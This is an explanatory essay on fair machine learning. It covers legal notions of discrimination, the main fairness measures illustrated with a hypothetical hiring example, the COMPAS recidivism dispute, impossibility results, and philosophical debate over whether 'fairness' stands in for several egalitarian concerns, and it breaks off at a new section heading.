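# Discrimination, fairness and equality in the study of fair machine learning

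## What the words mean and how fairness is measured

Fair machine learning is a field of computer science that studies how predictive systems treat different groups of people. Such a system learns from records of past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and estimates how likely the same outcome is for someone new. Banks, employers and courts use these estimates to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Researchers have proposed many fairness measures, which are mathematical conditions that a system must meet to count as fair. Most compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a feature such as race or sex that law or morality usually forbids as a basis for treating people differently.

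Lawyers and philosophers argued about fairness and discrimination long before anyone wrote these formulas, and they draw distinctions that the formulas may not capture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, scholars in the field often talk past one another because they have not made clear what they think fairness requires.

### From discrimination to fairness

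Early researchers who built fairness conditions into machine learning called their work "discrimination-aware data mining", and "fair" became the usual word only later. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, writes that the change may seem trivial to computer scientists but that philosophers have worked hard on the distinction between the two terms, since an act can be unfair without being discriminatory.

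The change in vocabulary from "discrimination" to "fairness" was gradual. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) cite a 2008 paper by Pedreshi and colleagues as early work. That paper used logical rules to look for discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro use both vocabularies, presenting "a criterion for discrimination" as a contribution to measuring fairness. A year later, "fair machine learning" was in use as a keyword for papers. Some papers still use the old name, including Shingaki and Kuroki (2024). In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat "unfairness" and "discrimination" as rough synonyms, except that "discrimination" puts more weight on the decision-maker's agency.

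The early definitions owe much to law. British lawyers distinguish direct discrimination, which is treating people worse because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, which is using a neutral rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The near equivalents in US law are disparate treatment, which requires intent, and disparate impact, which does not. Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court held that an employer can break the law by disproportionately excluding minority candidates, regardless of intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the statute, but by late 2026 the Justice Department, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and several other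 federal agencies had abandoned the doctrine, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

*Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (National Law Review, 2026) sets out the stages of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff first identifies a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

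Computer scientists adopted the first stage and mostly left out the rest. Feldman and colleagues, whose proposal Hardt and colleagues describe, based a formula for disparate impact on the "80% rule" used in American employment practice. Under this rule, the rate at which one group receives the favourable decision must be at least 80% of the other group's rate. The formula omits the employer's justification, and Binns calls comparisons of this kind blunt for that reason. If men reoffend more often than women but a prison service classes equal shares of each as high risk, some women will stay in prison longer although they are less likely to reoffend.

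### Some distinctions from philosophy

"Discrimination" can be a descriptive term for treating people differently by group, or a moralised term for treatment that is wrong by definition. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that complaints about discrimination can sound odd in machine learning, where telling people apart is often the whole purpose of the system. They reserve the word for treatment that systematically disadvantages one social group relative to others. A claim that an algorithm discriminates may therefore be a serious accusation or a statement of the obvious, so it is worth checking which sense the writer intends.

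Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for treating a person according to a generalisation about a group they belong to. Binns gives the example of an employer who rejects a smoker because smokers are, on average, less productive. Every predictive system does something similar. People disagree about whether, and when, this is wrong.

Another distinction, drawn by the philosopher Joel Feinberg in 1974, is between comparative justice, where what a person is due depends on how others fare, and non-comparative justice, where it does not. An exam candidate whose script is marked more strictly than everyone else's has a comparative complaint, which would disappear if the examiner marked all the scripts just as strictly. If the examiner marks a candidate's correct answers wrong, the complaint is non-comparative, and it would remain even if the examiner treated every other script the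 same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars would reserve "fairness" for comparative complaints and call the others matters of justice. People who write about algorithms raise both kinds.

Egalitarianism is the family of views on which people are equals and certain inequalities ought to be avoided or corrected, though egalitarians disagree about which ones. Distributive egalitarians focus on how a society shares out goods such as income or opportunity. Relational egalitarians focus on how people relate to one another, and object to hierarchy and exclusion even when goods are shared equally. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in Nathalie Smuha's volume on AI and law, presents the relational view as a criticism of John Rawls's distributive approach. Binns proposes that "fairness" in machine learning stands in for several egalitarian concerns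 rather than a single one.

### The measures at work on 450 applicants

A hypothetical example makes the measures easier to compare. An employer gives 450 job applicants an aptitude test and uses the results to predict who is qualified. Three hundred applicants belong to a disadvantaged minority and 150 to the majority. Because other employers discriminate against the minority, many of its qualified members are still looking for work, so a larger share of the minority applicants are qualified. The test is good but imperfect.

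| Group | Prediction | Actually qualified | Actually unqualified | Share of predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Qualified | 180 | 20 | 90% of 200 |
| Minority | Not qualified | 10 | 90 | 90% of 100 |
| Majority | Qualified | 45 | 5 | 90% of 50 |
| Majority | Not qualified | 10 | 90 | 90% of 100 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the property being predicted. Here it is 63% for the minority (190 of 300) and 37% for the majority (55 of 150). In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that a person has the property, Ŷ = 1 means that the system predicts it, and A is the person's group. The vertical bar means "given that".

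Fairness through unawareness is the oldest idea and the closest to a ban on direct discrimination. It requires that the system not receive the protected attribute as an input. Hardt and colleagues call this ineffective because of "redundant encodings", meaning that other features usually carry enough information to reconstruct the protected attribute. A system that never receives anyone's race can still sort people by race if postcodes and school names reveal it. We cannot tell from the table whether the aptitude test meets this condition, because the table records only the system's outputs.

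Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that each group receive the favourable prediction at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = minority) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = majority)

The test selects 200 of 300 minority applicants (67%) and 50 of 150 majority applicants (33%), so it fails demographic parity. It also fails the 80% rule, since the lower rate is half the higher one. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, both of which they trace to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, an employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, even a flawless predictor fails it when base rates differ. A flawless aptitude test would select 63% of the minority and 37% of the majority. If the employer kept the total at 250 and equalised the rates, about 83 places would go to the majority group,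 which has only 55 qualified applicants, so at least 28 unqualified people would be selected.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as a replacement. It compares like with like by looking separately at people who have the property and people who lack it:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = minority) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = majority), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, the formula requires equal true positive rates, the share of people with the property whom the system correctly identifies. With y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, the share of people without the property whom the system wrongly flags. The test passes 180 of the 190 qualified minority applicants (95%) and 45 of the 55 qualified majority applicants (82%). It also passes 20 of the 110 unqualified minority applicants (18%) and 5 of the 95 unqualified majority applicants (5%). The test fails both parts of the condition.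 It therefore also fails the weaker version that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording makes an easy mistake by defining the denominator of the false positive rate as everyone *predicted* to have the trait. On that definition, the figures would be 20 out of 200 and 5 out of 50, or 10% in both groups, and the most famous disagreement in the field would have no basis.

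A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues consider an advantage of the measure. But a useless predictor can satisfy it too. If the employer passed everybody, the true and false positive rates would both be 100% in each group. The measure is comparative in Feinberg's sense, so it doesn't help an applicant whom a bad test misjudges if the test misjudges the other group just as often.

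Predictive parity turns the question round. It starts from the prediction and requires that a given prediction turn out correct equally often in each group:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = minority) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = majority)

The quantity on each side is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Some researchers require only that PPV be equal across groups. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) also requires equal negative predictive values, the share of "not qualified" predictions that are correct. The aptitude test meets both definitions because both values are 90% in each group.

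Many systems produce a score rather than a yes or a no. For these there is calibration within groups, which requires that in every group the share of people with a given score who are in fact positive equal that score:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

If the employer attaches a score of 0.9 to each "qualified" and 0.1 to each "not qualified", the test is perfectly calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain why calibration is desirable in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance for one group and a 60% chance for the other, anyone using the scores would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Some authors use "calibration" for a weaker condition, which requires a score to indicate the same likelihood in each group but not to equal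 that likelihood.

Although calibration and predictive parity sound similar, a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once a cutoff is used to make decisions. Suppose the employer accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, and the accepted applicants all score 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other. The scores are accurate for both groups, but the positive predictive values are 60% and 90%, and predictive parity requires them to be equal.

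Counterfactual fairness is a later proposal, by Kusner and colleagues. A person's prediction must be what it would have been had their protected attribute been different. In symbols, with the arrow marking an imagined change of group from a to a′ and its consequences:

Ŷ(A ← a) = Ŷ(A ← a′)

In Binns's example, a woman should get the same classification she would have got had she been born a man. Checking this requires a causal model, which is an account of how group membership affects schooling, test scores and whatever else the system uses. A table of outcomes is not enough, and two people with different models may reach different verdicts on the same system.

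Unlike this proposal, the measures that work with rates are "oblivious", Hardt and colleagues' term for measures that depend only on how predictions, outcomes and group membership are jointly distributed. Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity are all oblivious. Such measures are attractive because an outsider can check them without seeing inside the system. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations can have quite different causal structures, and differ intuitively in how fair they are, while every oblivious test, including their own, gives the same result on both.

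### Why the measures conflict

The aptitude test satisfies predictive parity and calibration and violates equalised odds. That is no accident of the numbers. For any yes-or-no predictor, four quantities are tied together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here p is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate and TPR is the true positive rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity with one minus the false negative rate in place of TPR.

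The identity comes from counting the people whom the system predicts positive. Among them, the ratio of mistaken to correct predictions is (1 − PPV) / PPV. The number of mistaken predictions is FPR times the number of people who lack the property, and the number of correct ones is TPR times the number who have it. Dividing the first number by the second gives another expression for the same ratio. Setting the two expressions equal, and substituting p / (1 − p) for the ratio of people who have the property to those who lack it, gives the identity.

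For the minority applicants the three factors are 190/110, 1/9 and 180/190. Their product is 0.18, which is the false positive rate in the table. For the majority they are 55/95, 1/9 and 45/55, and the product is 0.05. The middle factor is the same in both groups because the test satisfies predictive parity. The first factor is about three times as large for the minority, so if the true positive rates were equal as well, the minority's false positive rate would be about three times the majority's. A test that makes errors therefore cannot satisfy predictive parity and also have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates when the base rates differ.

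Hardt and colleagues describe a way to achieve equalised odds by adjusting a trained system's predictions, at random if necessary, without changing the system itself. If both kinds of error count equally, the best adjustment here is to reject at random about 23 of the 200 minority applicants predicted to be qualified and to accept at random about 11 of the 100 majority applicants predicted to be unqualified. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%, but the number of errors rises from 45 to about 72. Predictive parity is also lost, because a prediction of "qualified" is still right 90% of the time for the minority but only 75% of the time for the majority.

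Hardt and colleagues regard the loss of accuracy as a useful incentive because it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can respond by collecting better data. In the example, the employer does bear a burden, but so do about 21 qualified minority applicants whom the lottery rejects. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether the original test was unfair, which is a moral question.

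The identity still allows equal true positive rates, whatever the base rates are, if the system never flags anyone wrongly, because PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. But if negative predictive values must also be equal, groups with different base rates must have different false negative rates unless both rates are zero. This follows from the same counting applied to negative predictions.

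Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores. They require calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions, which extend equalised odds from yes-or-no predictions to scores. The balance conditions are that people who have the property receive the same average score in each group, and that people who lack it do too. A system can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

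The reason is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate p. Write y for the average score of those who have the property and x for the average score of those who lack it. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. On the aptitude test, which gives scores of 0.9 or 0.1, qualified applicants average 0.86 in the minority and 0.75 in the majority, while unqualified applicants average 0.25 in the minority and 0.14 in the majority. Both groups satisfy the equation, but with different values of x and y.

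Kleinberg and colleagues show that a system can meet the three conditions even approximately only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The same constraint applies when a panel of human judges, rather than a computer, assigns the risk scores.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, the company Northpointe's tool for estimating the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Officials in many US states and localities use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It bases its estimate on answers to a series of questions and does not use race as an input, so it satisfies fairness through unawareness.

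In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues concluded in an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. They checked whether people COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 reoffended within two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have been labelled low risk. COMPAS therefore violated equalised odds. A positive prediction here is a high-risk label, which is bad for the defendant, so both differences went against black defendants.

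Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Black and white defendants whom it rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate. Flores and colleagues, who criticised ProPublica independently, argued that calibration was the proper test and showed that COMPAS passed it.

Chouldechova reanalyzed the same data, restricted to 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, and confirmed both sets of findings. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity at any "high risk" cutoff of 4 or above on its ten-point scale. Error rates for black and white defendants still differed widely at a cutoff of 7, which some critics had considered more suitable than ProPublica's cutoff of 4.

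With equal predictive values, the two groups' error rates had to differ, because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones. Under the identity, those base rates with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high. The true positive rate was in fact higher for black defendants, which pushed the ratio further towards the "nearly twice" that ProPublica reported. Both sides' calculations were correct. ProPublica had compared people who went on to behave alike, and Northpointe had compared people who had received the same rating, so both can claim to be treating like cases alike.

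A tool can satisfy predictive parity and still produce disparate impact, because its error rates can differ between groups. Chouldechova shows this with a simple sentencing policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among defendants who will not reoffend, the gap between the average penalties for black and white defendants is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If the penalties are a year apart and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for black defendants, black defendants who will not reoffend serve on average about ten weeks more than white defendants who will not reoffend.

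Kleinberg and colleagues take recidivism to mean future *arrest*, and arrests depend on the police as well as on the people they arrest. If officers are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, then some of the gap between the base rates of 51% and 39% reflects policing. The identity would still hold for the recorded figures, but it would describe rearrest, which is only a stand-in for the property that courts care about.

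Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend any of the measures over the others, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Many later writers have been less cautious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the COMPAS affair gave rise to a widespread assumption that some formula must matter to whether an algorithm is fair. The theorems are usually described as showing that fairness is impossible. Green and Hu, whom the entry quotes, reject this description as "mistaking the map for the territory", because the incompatibility is between statistics. Their objection is sound as far as it goes, since the theorems show that certain rates cannot all be equal, and a further, moral argument is needed to show that fairness requires any of them to be.

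## Fairness as a stand-in for several egalitarian concerns

Binns doubts that fairness has a single definition that could be used to find the right formula. In the 2018 conference paper that gave the placeholder view its name, he writes that "fairness" in this field is "best understood as a placeholder term for a variety of normative egalitarian considerations". He looks to equality because he finds that two well-known accounts of what makes discrimination wrong fit algorithms badly.

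### Why not just call it discrimination?

Richard Arneson, Thomas Scanlon and Annabelle Lever, among others, defend accounts on which discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's mental state. An employer who picks a man over an equally qualified woman does wrong because he is hostile to women or prefers men. A predictive system has no hostility or contempt, so on these accounts it cannot wrongfully discriminate, however unequal its results.

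Binns allows for exceptions. A data scientist might build in a bias on purpose or negligently ignore a disparity, or a system might learn from prejudiced human judgements. He calls these special cases, but the last may be common, since any hiring system that learns from managers' past choices could be an example. Still, some disparities don't come from anyone's attitude. Unequal base rates and equal predictive values would have produced different error rates in COMPAS whatever anyone at Northpointe felt about black defendants.

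On another popular account, discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. Border officers who search travellers from Muslim-majority countries more closely because of a generalisation about terrorism do not consider each traveller on his or her own merits. This account is too broad when applied to algorithms. It would make every deterministic model discriminatory, because such a model gives the same output for any two people with the same recorded attributes.

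Binns reports two objections to this account. The first is that it makes generalisations about smokers as wrong as generalisations about women, although smokers are not obviously victims of discrimination. The second, from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, is that decision-makers cannot avoid generalising. An employer who stops asking about smoking and sets a productivity test is still generalising, from test scores to performance at work, and unless the test is perfect some good workers will fail it. The real complaint may be about generalising too crudely, in which case the remedy would be a better predictor, if the employer can afford one.

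That account is incomplete. Later in the same article, Binns suggests that airport security systems perhaps should not single out one group for extra checks even if the groups' base rates really do differ. Better prediction would not answer that objection, because the objection is about equality and concerns the heavier burden placed on one group. He proposes that egalitarian norms "might provide a better footing" for a theory of algorithmic fairness.

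The argument by elimination considers only two accounts of why discrimination is wrong, one that requires a hostile state of mind and one that requires a ban on generalising. It omits accounts that locate the wrong in the harm discrimination does or in the demeaning message it carries, which require neither.

Binns deliberately leaves open whether the unfairness he describes is itself a kind of discrimination. Philosophers disagree about how discrimination relates to equality. Elisa Holmes thinks the connection between anti-discrimination law and equality is negligible at best, while Shlomi Segall holds that only egalitarian norms can account for everything that is wrong with discrimination. Binns wants to explain when and why a system is unfair, and he can do that without taking a side. He adds that people may still be justified in calling a system racist or sexist, as shorthand or for rhetorical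 force. Someone who thinks discrimination is a separate wrong can therefore accept much of what follows.

### Four questions the word leaves open

Egalitarians disagree about what should be equal. The candidates include welfare, resources such as income, capabilities (what a person is actually able to do) and political status. According to Binns, most researchers in fair machine learning ignore this disagreement and assume that a given outcome is worth the same to everybody. A bank's automated loan decisions mainly affect resources. When a platform's algorithm bans people from an online discussion, they may lose welfare or capabilities instead. The same ban may also harm some people far more than others, such as someone who cannot leave the house and may have no other company.

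*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) argues that a long-standing objection to Rawls also applies to machine learning systems that put his theory into practice. Capability theorists object that Rawls uses the wrong measure of justice and that this biases his theory against disabled people. The same income, for instance, buys less mobility for someone who needs a wheelchair.

Binns also borrows the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of social life have their own standards of fairness. Requiring people to pass a test before they can vote is wrong even if everyone has an equal opportunity to take it, because a vote should not depend on talent or effort, but a test for a job seems acceptable. If this is right, equality of opportunity may suit a system that picks candidates for interview, while a system that selects airline passengers for extra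 checks may have to meet demographic parity, for the sake of social solidarity.

The boundaries between spheres are hard to draw. Bail is difficult to place because liberty is a basic civil right, but officials take it away based on what a person has done or may do. The argument supports demographic parity if COMPAS belongs to the civil sphere, and equality of opportunity if it belongs with jobs and insurance. Assigning a system to a sphere therefore largely determines the choice of measure, so the assignment needs its own defence.

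Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from free choices and informed gambles, but object to those that result from brute luck. Critics of COMPAS have concentrated on its different effects on black and white defendants. Binns points out that some of the features it uses, such as crime in a defendant's family, social circle or neighbourhood, are often not a matter of choice. These features are objectionable partly because they correlate with race in the United States. But a luck egalitarian would object to them even without that correlation, and would object equally on behalf of a white defendant whose brother is in prison.

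Removing such a feature can disadvantage some defendants. Suppose that 60% of defendants from one neighbourhood reoffend and 30% of those from another of the same size, and that the tool has no other way to tell them apart. Without the neighbourhood, the tool estimates everyone's risk at 45%. This benefits defendants from the first neighbourhood but overstates the risk of those from the second by half, although they are no more responsible for where they grew up than the first group. A luck egalitarian can reply that their low scores were good luck in the first place.

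A disadvantage can be unfair even when it results from a person's own choice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that luck egalitarians would not compensate people who give up paid work to care for dependants. Binns applies this objection to COMPAS, suggesting that someone who stays in a high-crime neighbourhood to make a difference there may deserve protection from a higher risk score.

Finally, it may matter how an inequality arose. Derek Parfit's word for egalitarians who object to the way people produced an inequality, and not to inequality as such, is "deontic". Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes a related point about racial profiling. Statistics about crime are often facts about how people choose to act, including what the white majority does or fails to do, so nobody can take them for granted when justifying a policy. In the case of COMPAS, a deontic egalitarian would want to know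 why the base rates differed in the first place. Binns concedes that the answer may not settle which measure to use. (He also mentions unfairness in how systems represent social groups, which need not involve distributing anything.)

Anyone who complains of an unfair inequality can be asked all of these questions: what is unequal, in which sphere of life, whether the people concerned chose it, and how it came about. So one could also say that "fairness" has a single meaning, with blanks that the answers fill in. Someone choosing a measure has to answer the questions either way, so it hardly matters to them whether "fairness" has one meaning or several.

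### One concern, two measures

Specifying which concern "fairness" stands for can also resolve an apparent conflict between group and individual fairness, which computer scientists often contrast. *Group fairness* covers the measures that compare rates between groups. *Individual fairness*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar outcomes, so someone must first define how similar any two people are. The two seem to clash when an employer adjusts a system that had favoured men, and a rejected man then points to women who got interviews with qualifications very like his. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that they do not conflict in principle.

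His main example is college admissions. Suppose applicants in group A have lower average scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, than applicants in group B. If the college concludes that group A faces more adversity and that this lowers its members' scores by 100 points on average, it could adopt an individual measure with an adjusted scale, on which a score of 1500 from group A counts as similar to 1600 from group B, or it could adopt demographic parity. If the college instead concludes that the gap comes from the applicants' own choices, it could compare raw scores or require calibration.

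| What the college believes about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices explain it | Compare people on raw scores | Calibration |
| Unjust social structures explain it | Adjust scores by group, then compare | Demographic parity |

The real disagreement is about what caused the gap, which is how the rows of the table differ. Binns applies the same scheme to the COMPAS dispute, associating equal false positive rates with the assumption of structural bias and calibration with the assumption that the disparities are benign. Both are group measures, so the dispute is not between individual and group fairness.

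The pairings are looser than they appear in the table. Adding 100 points makes up for the whole gap only if adversity explains the whole gap. If group A is 150 points behind on average, the adjusted scale leaves 50 points in place, while demographic parity ignores the remaining 50. People can also want calibration without thinking that the disparities are benign. A judge might blame unequal rearrest rates on generations of injustice and still want a risk score to mean the same thing for every defendant. The argument does establish the more modest claim that a college is in no position to choose between the measures until it has decided what caused the gap.

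Individual fairness also does not provide what people may want when they ask to be treated as individuals. An individually fair model still generalises, because it gives the same result to any two applicants with the same recorded features. Binns suggests that perhaps nobody should use machine learning in settings where case-by-case judgement is what matters.

### From moral theory to a formula

*Fairness and Machine Fairness*, by the philosophers Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, gives the fullest later defence of the placeholder view. On their account, fundamental moral principles and the relevant facts together justify a mid-level egalitarian principle, which in turn justifies a fairness measure. One example of a fundamental principle is the utilitarian principle of doing whatever produces the most well-being. Mid-level principles include luck egalitarianism and formal equality of opportunity,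 which requires that a post be open to all applicants and go to the best qualified.

Airport checks can illustrate how the layers connect. Suppose that being searched is humiliating, that groups who feel singled out stop cooperating with the police, and that searching one group more than others catches hardly any additional offenders. A utilitarian then has reason to adopt the rule that no group should be searched more than another, and demographic parity is a natural check on whether a system follows it. In hiring, however, the same utilitarian may favour formal equality of opportunity if choosing the best-qualified person makes an employer more productive and rejected applicants can easily find work elsewhere. Demographic parity is a poor check on that principle.

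Several measures can therefore be correct, each in its own setting, so a counterexample from one setting does not rule out a measure in another. Even if demographic parity gives an absurd result in hiring, it may still be the right measure at an airport.

People can also agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. Contractualists, who hold that a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, may join utilitarians in supporting equal searches, because the people whom officers search most could reasonably object to anything else. The people who run the airport can adopt the rule without settling that disagreement.

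Disagreement can also arise at any layer. People who disagree about a measure may differ about fundamental morality, the facts, which mid-level principle the facts support, or whether the formula tracks that principle. On the last point, Castro and colleagues find that none of the three measures they examine always aligns with any of their three egalitarian ideals.

On this picture, a stubborn defender can attribute every counterexample to a change of context. To prevent this, the defender has to say in advance which facts about hiring or airports matter. The existence of several correct measures also does not show that "fairness" stands for several concerns. In the airport example, a single utilitarian principle lies behind both measures. Someone who thought that fairness was one thing, such as giving people what they have a claim to, could also expect different formulas to suit different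 settings.

### Three ways to read "placeholder"

The placeholder claim can be read in three ways, which Binns does not separate. It may be a description of how researchers talk, a claim that fairness in this field is nothing more than a set of egalitarian concerns, or advice to say which principle one means. Evidence against one reading may not count against the others.

Calling "fairness" a stand-in for several egalitarian concerns would be wrong if researchers all meant the same thing by the word, or if what they meant had little to do with equality. Several literature reviews bear on this, including one on the related word "bias". *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process human language. It found that 16% gave only vague motivations or none, and that 32% had no apparent moral concern and often focused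 on the system's performance. Some researchers used "racial bias" to describe a system that associated African American names with unpleasant words, while others used it for a filter that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair allocation of things like jobs and credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

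Blodgett and colleagues urged researchers to spell out what they meant by "bias", with little effect. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of major conferences and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of "bias" beyond a mathematical or technical one. Of those 155, 94 had appeared in the previous five years.

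The evidence on "fairness" itself is more mixed. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) analysed 310 articles and found that they lacked a shared, coherent agenda and made assumptions that may contradict one another. But *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) found that all 45 of the software engineering reviews it studied defined fairness as the absence of bias or discrimination in how a system distributes outcomes, while 23 of 25 human sciences papers treated fairness as shaped by history, power and structural inequality. Outside academic publishing, *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) found that the most common definition was non-discrimination or equal treatment (13 sources), followed by definitions on which fairness depends on the context (11).

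The unanimity of the 45 reviews is compatible with the placeholder view, because the definition they agree on is itself a placeholder. Valença and de Souza Santos report that definition as saying outcomes should not favour or harm anyone "unjustly", which leaves open nearly everything egalitarians argue about. Some of the unanimity is also probably an effect of the search, since the search terms included "algorithmic discrimination" and "algorithmic bias".

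There is good evidence that researchers use "fairness" without a settled meaning, but only weak evidence that they use it to stand for egalitarian concerns. Nearly a third of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues read had no apparent moral concern. In his lecture slides *Egalitarian justice and machine learning*, Binns (2021) notes that early researchers cited egalitarian philosophers, but that the measures typically focus on avoiding direct or indirect discrimination as the law defines it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies his placeholder phrase to most uses of "fairness", but attributes this to how researchers conceive of and measure fairness rather than to explicit theoretical choices. If that is right, the formulas may look egalitarian only because they compare groups. Blodgett and colleagues sorted papers by type of harm, and Valença and de Souza Santos sorted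 them by definition, so neither count shows how many researchers had an egalitarian principle in mind.

Binns's sentence could also be read as a claim about what fairness is, namely that it is only a set of egalitarian concerns. Counting papers cannot settle whether this is true, because a whole field might use a word loosely. A counterexample would be a case in which someone has a complaint of unfairness but there is no objectionable inequality. Non-comparative complaints, such as those of exam candidates who all suffer from the same bad marking, may be counterexamples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether they are properly complaints about fairness. If they are, fairness is more than a set of egalitarian concerns. The same would follow from a theory that gives fairness its own content, such as John Broome's theory of claims. Binns may not be committed to this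 reading, since his sentence is about how one research community uses the word.

The advice to name a principle is good only if researchers can follow it and doing so changes what someone does. Systems that generate pictures from text show why it might make a difference. Asked for pictures of nurses, a system could show equal numbers of men and women, or it could match the proportions in the actual workforce. A reader can assess the choice between these targets only if the researcher gives a reason for it. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, reports that researchers largely do not defend precise targets of this kind and recommends that they explain why they aim for one.

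Following the advice is harder. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, classified 1,570 papers by title and abstract and found that the share focused on a specific domain, such as health or criminal justice, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Most papers therefore do not focus on a particular setting. If Castro and colleagues are right that the appropriate principle varies with the setting, the researchers who write these papers cannot say which principle applies, though they could still say which one their method would serve.

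Missing data are a further obstacle. Judging how far people are responsible for their position may require information about their circumstances and life experience, and Binns points out that the available data typically omit this.

### Does an egalitarian theory fit inside one model?

By 2021 Binns was asking whether anyone should turn political principles for whole societies into constraints on a classifier, though his slides don't answer the question. One difficulty is that Rawls intended his principles for the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main institutions taken together, not for each decision people make within them. Binns also warns of fallacies of composition, in which someone wrongly assumes that what is true of each part is true of the whole.

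For example, the aptitude test with 450 applicants selected a larger share of the minority than of the majority. Other employers had turned away qualified members of the minority. Imposing demographic parity without changing the total number selected would move about 33 places from the minority to the majority. This would make the employer's decisions more equal but the labour market as a whole less equal.

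Binns also asks who is responsible for correcting an injustice. The employer in the example did not cause the minority's disadvantage, and egalitarians disagree about whether the duty to correct it falls only on the state and other institutions or on individuals as well. He asks, too, whether a theory of an ideal society is useful in one that is far from ideal. He distinguishes three levels at which people might apply egalitarian justice: the situation, the institution and the system. A bank that calls itself luck egalitarian would therefore still have to say whether it means to correct for bad luck in each loan decision, across its lending as a whole, or only by supporting reforms outside the bank.

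## Discrimination as a separate wrong

Binns turned to equality after finding that two accounts of wrongful discrimination fit algorithms badly, but philosophers have proposed several others. If one of them fits, a woman turned down for a job by an algorithm may object to being held back for being a woman, which is a separate complaint from one about how society distributes jobs or how women fare compared with men.

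To compare the accounts, suppose a software company uses a model to score job applicants from their CVs. The model learned from records of 1,000 past engineers, 600 men and 400 women, in which anyone who stayed at least three years counts as a success. By that measure, 60% of the men and 40% of the women succeeded. Many of the women left because they could not combine the job's late-night work with caring for children. The company deleted sex from the records before training, but the model still scores women lower on average because it raises scores for a mathematics degree and lowers them for graduates of five women's colleges. Nobody at the company intended this or knew about it.

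### What discrimination is

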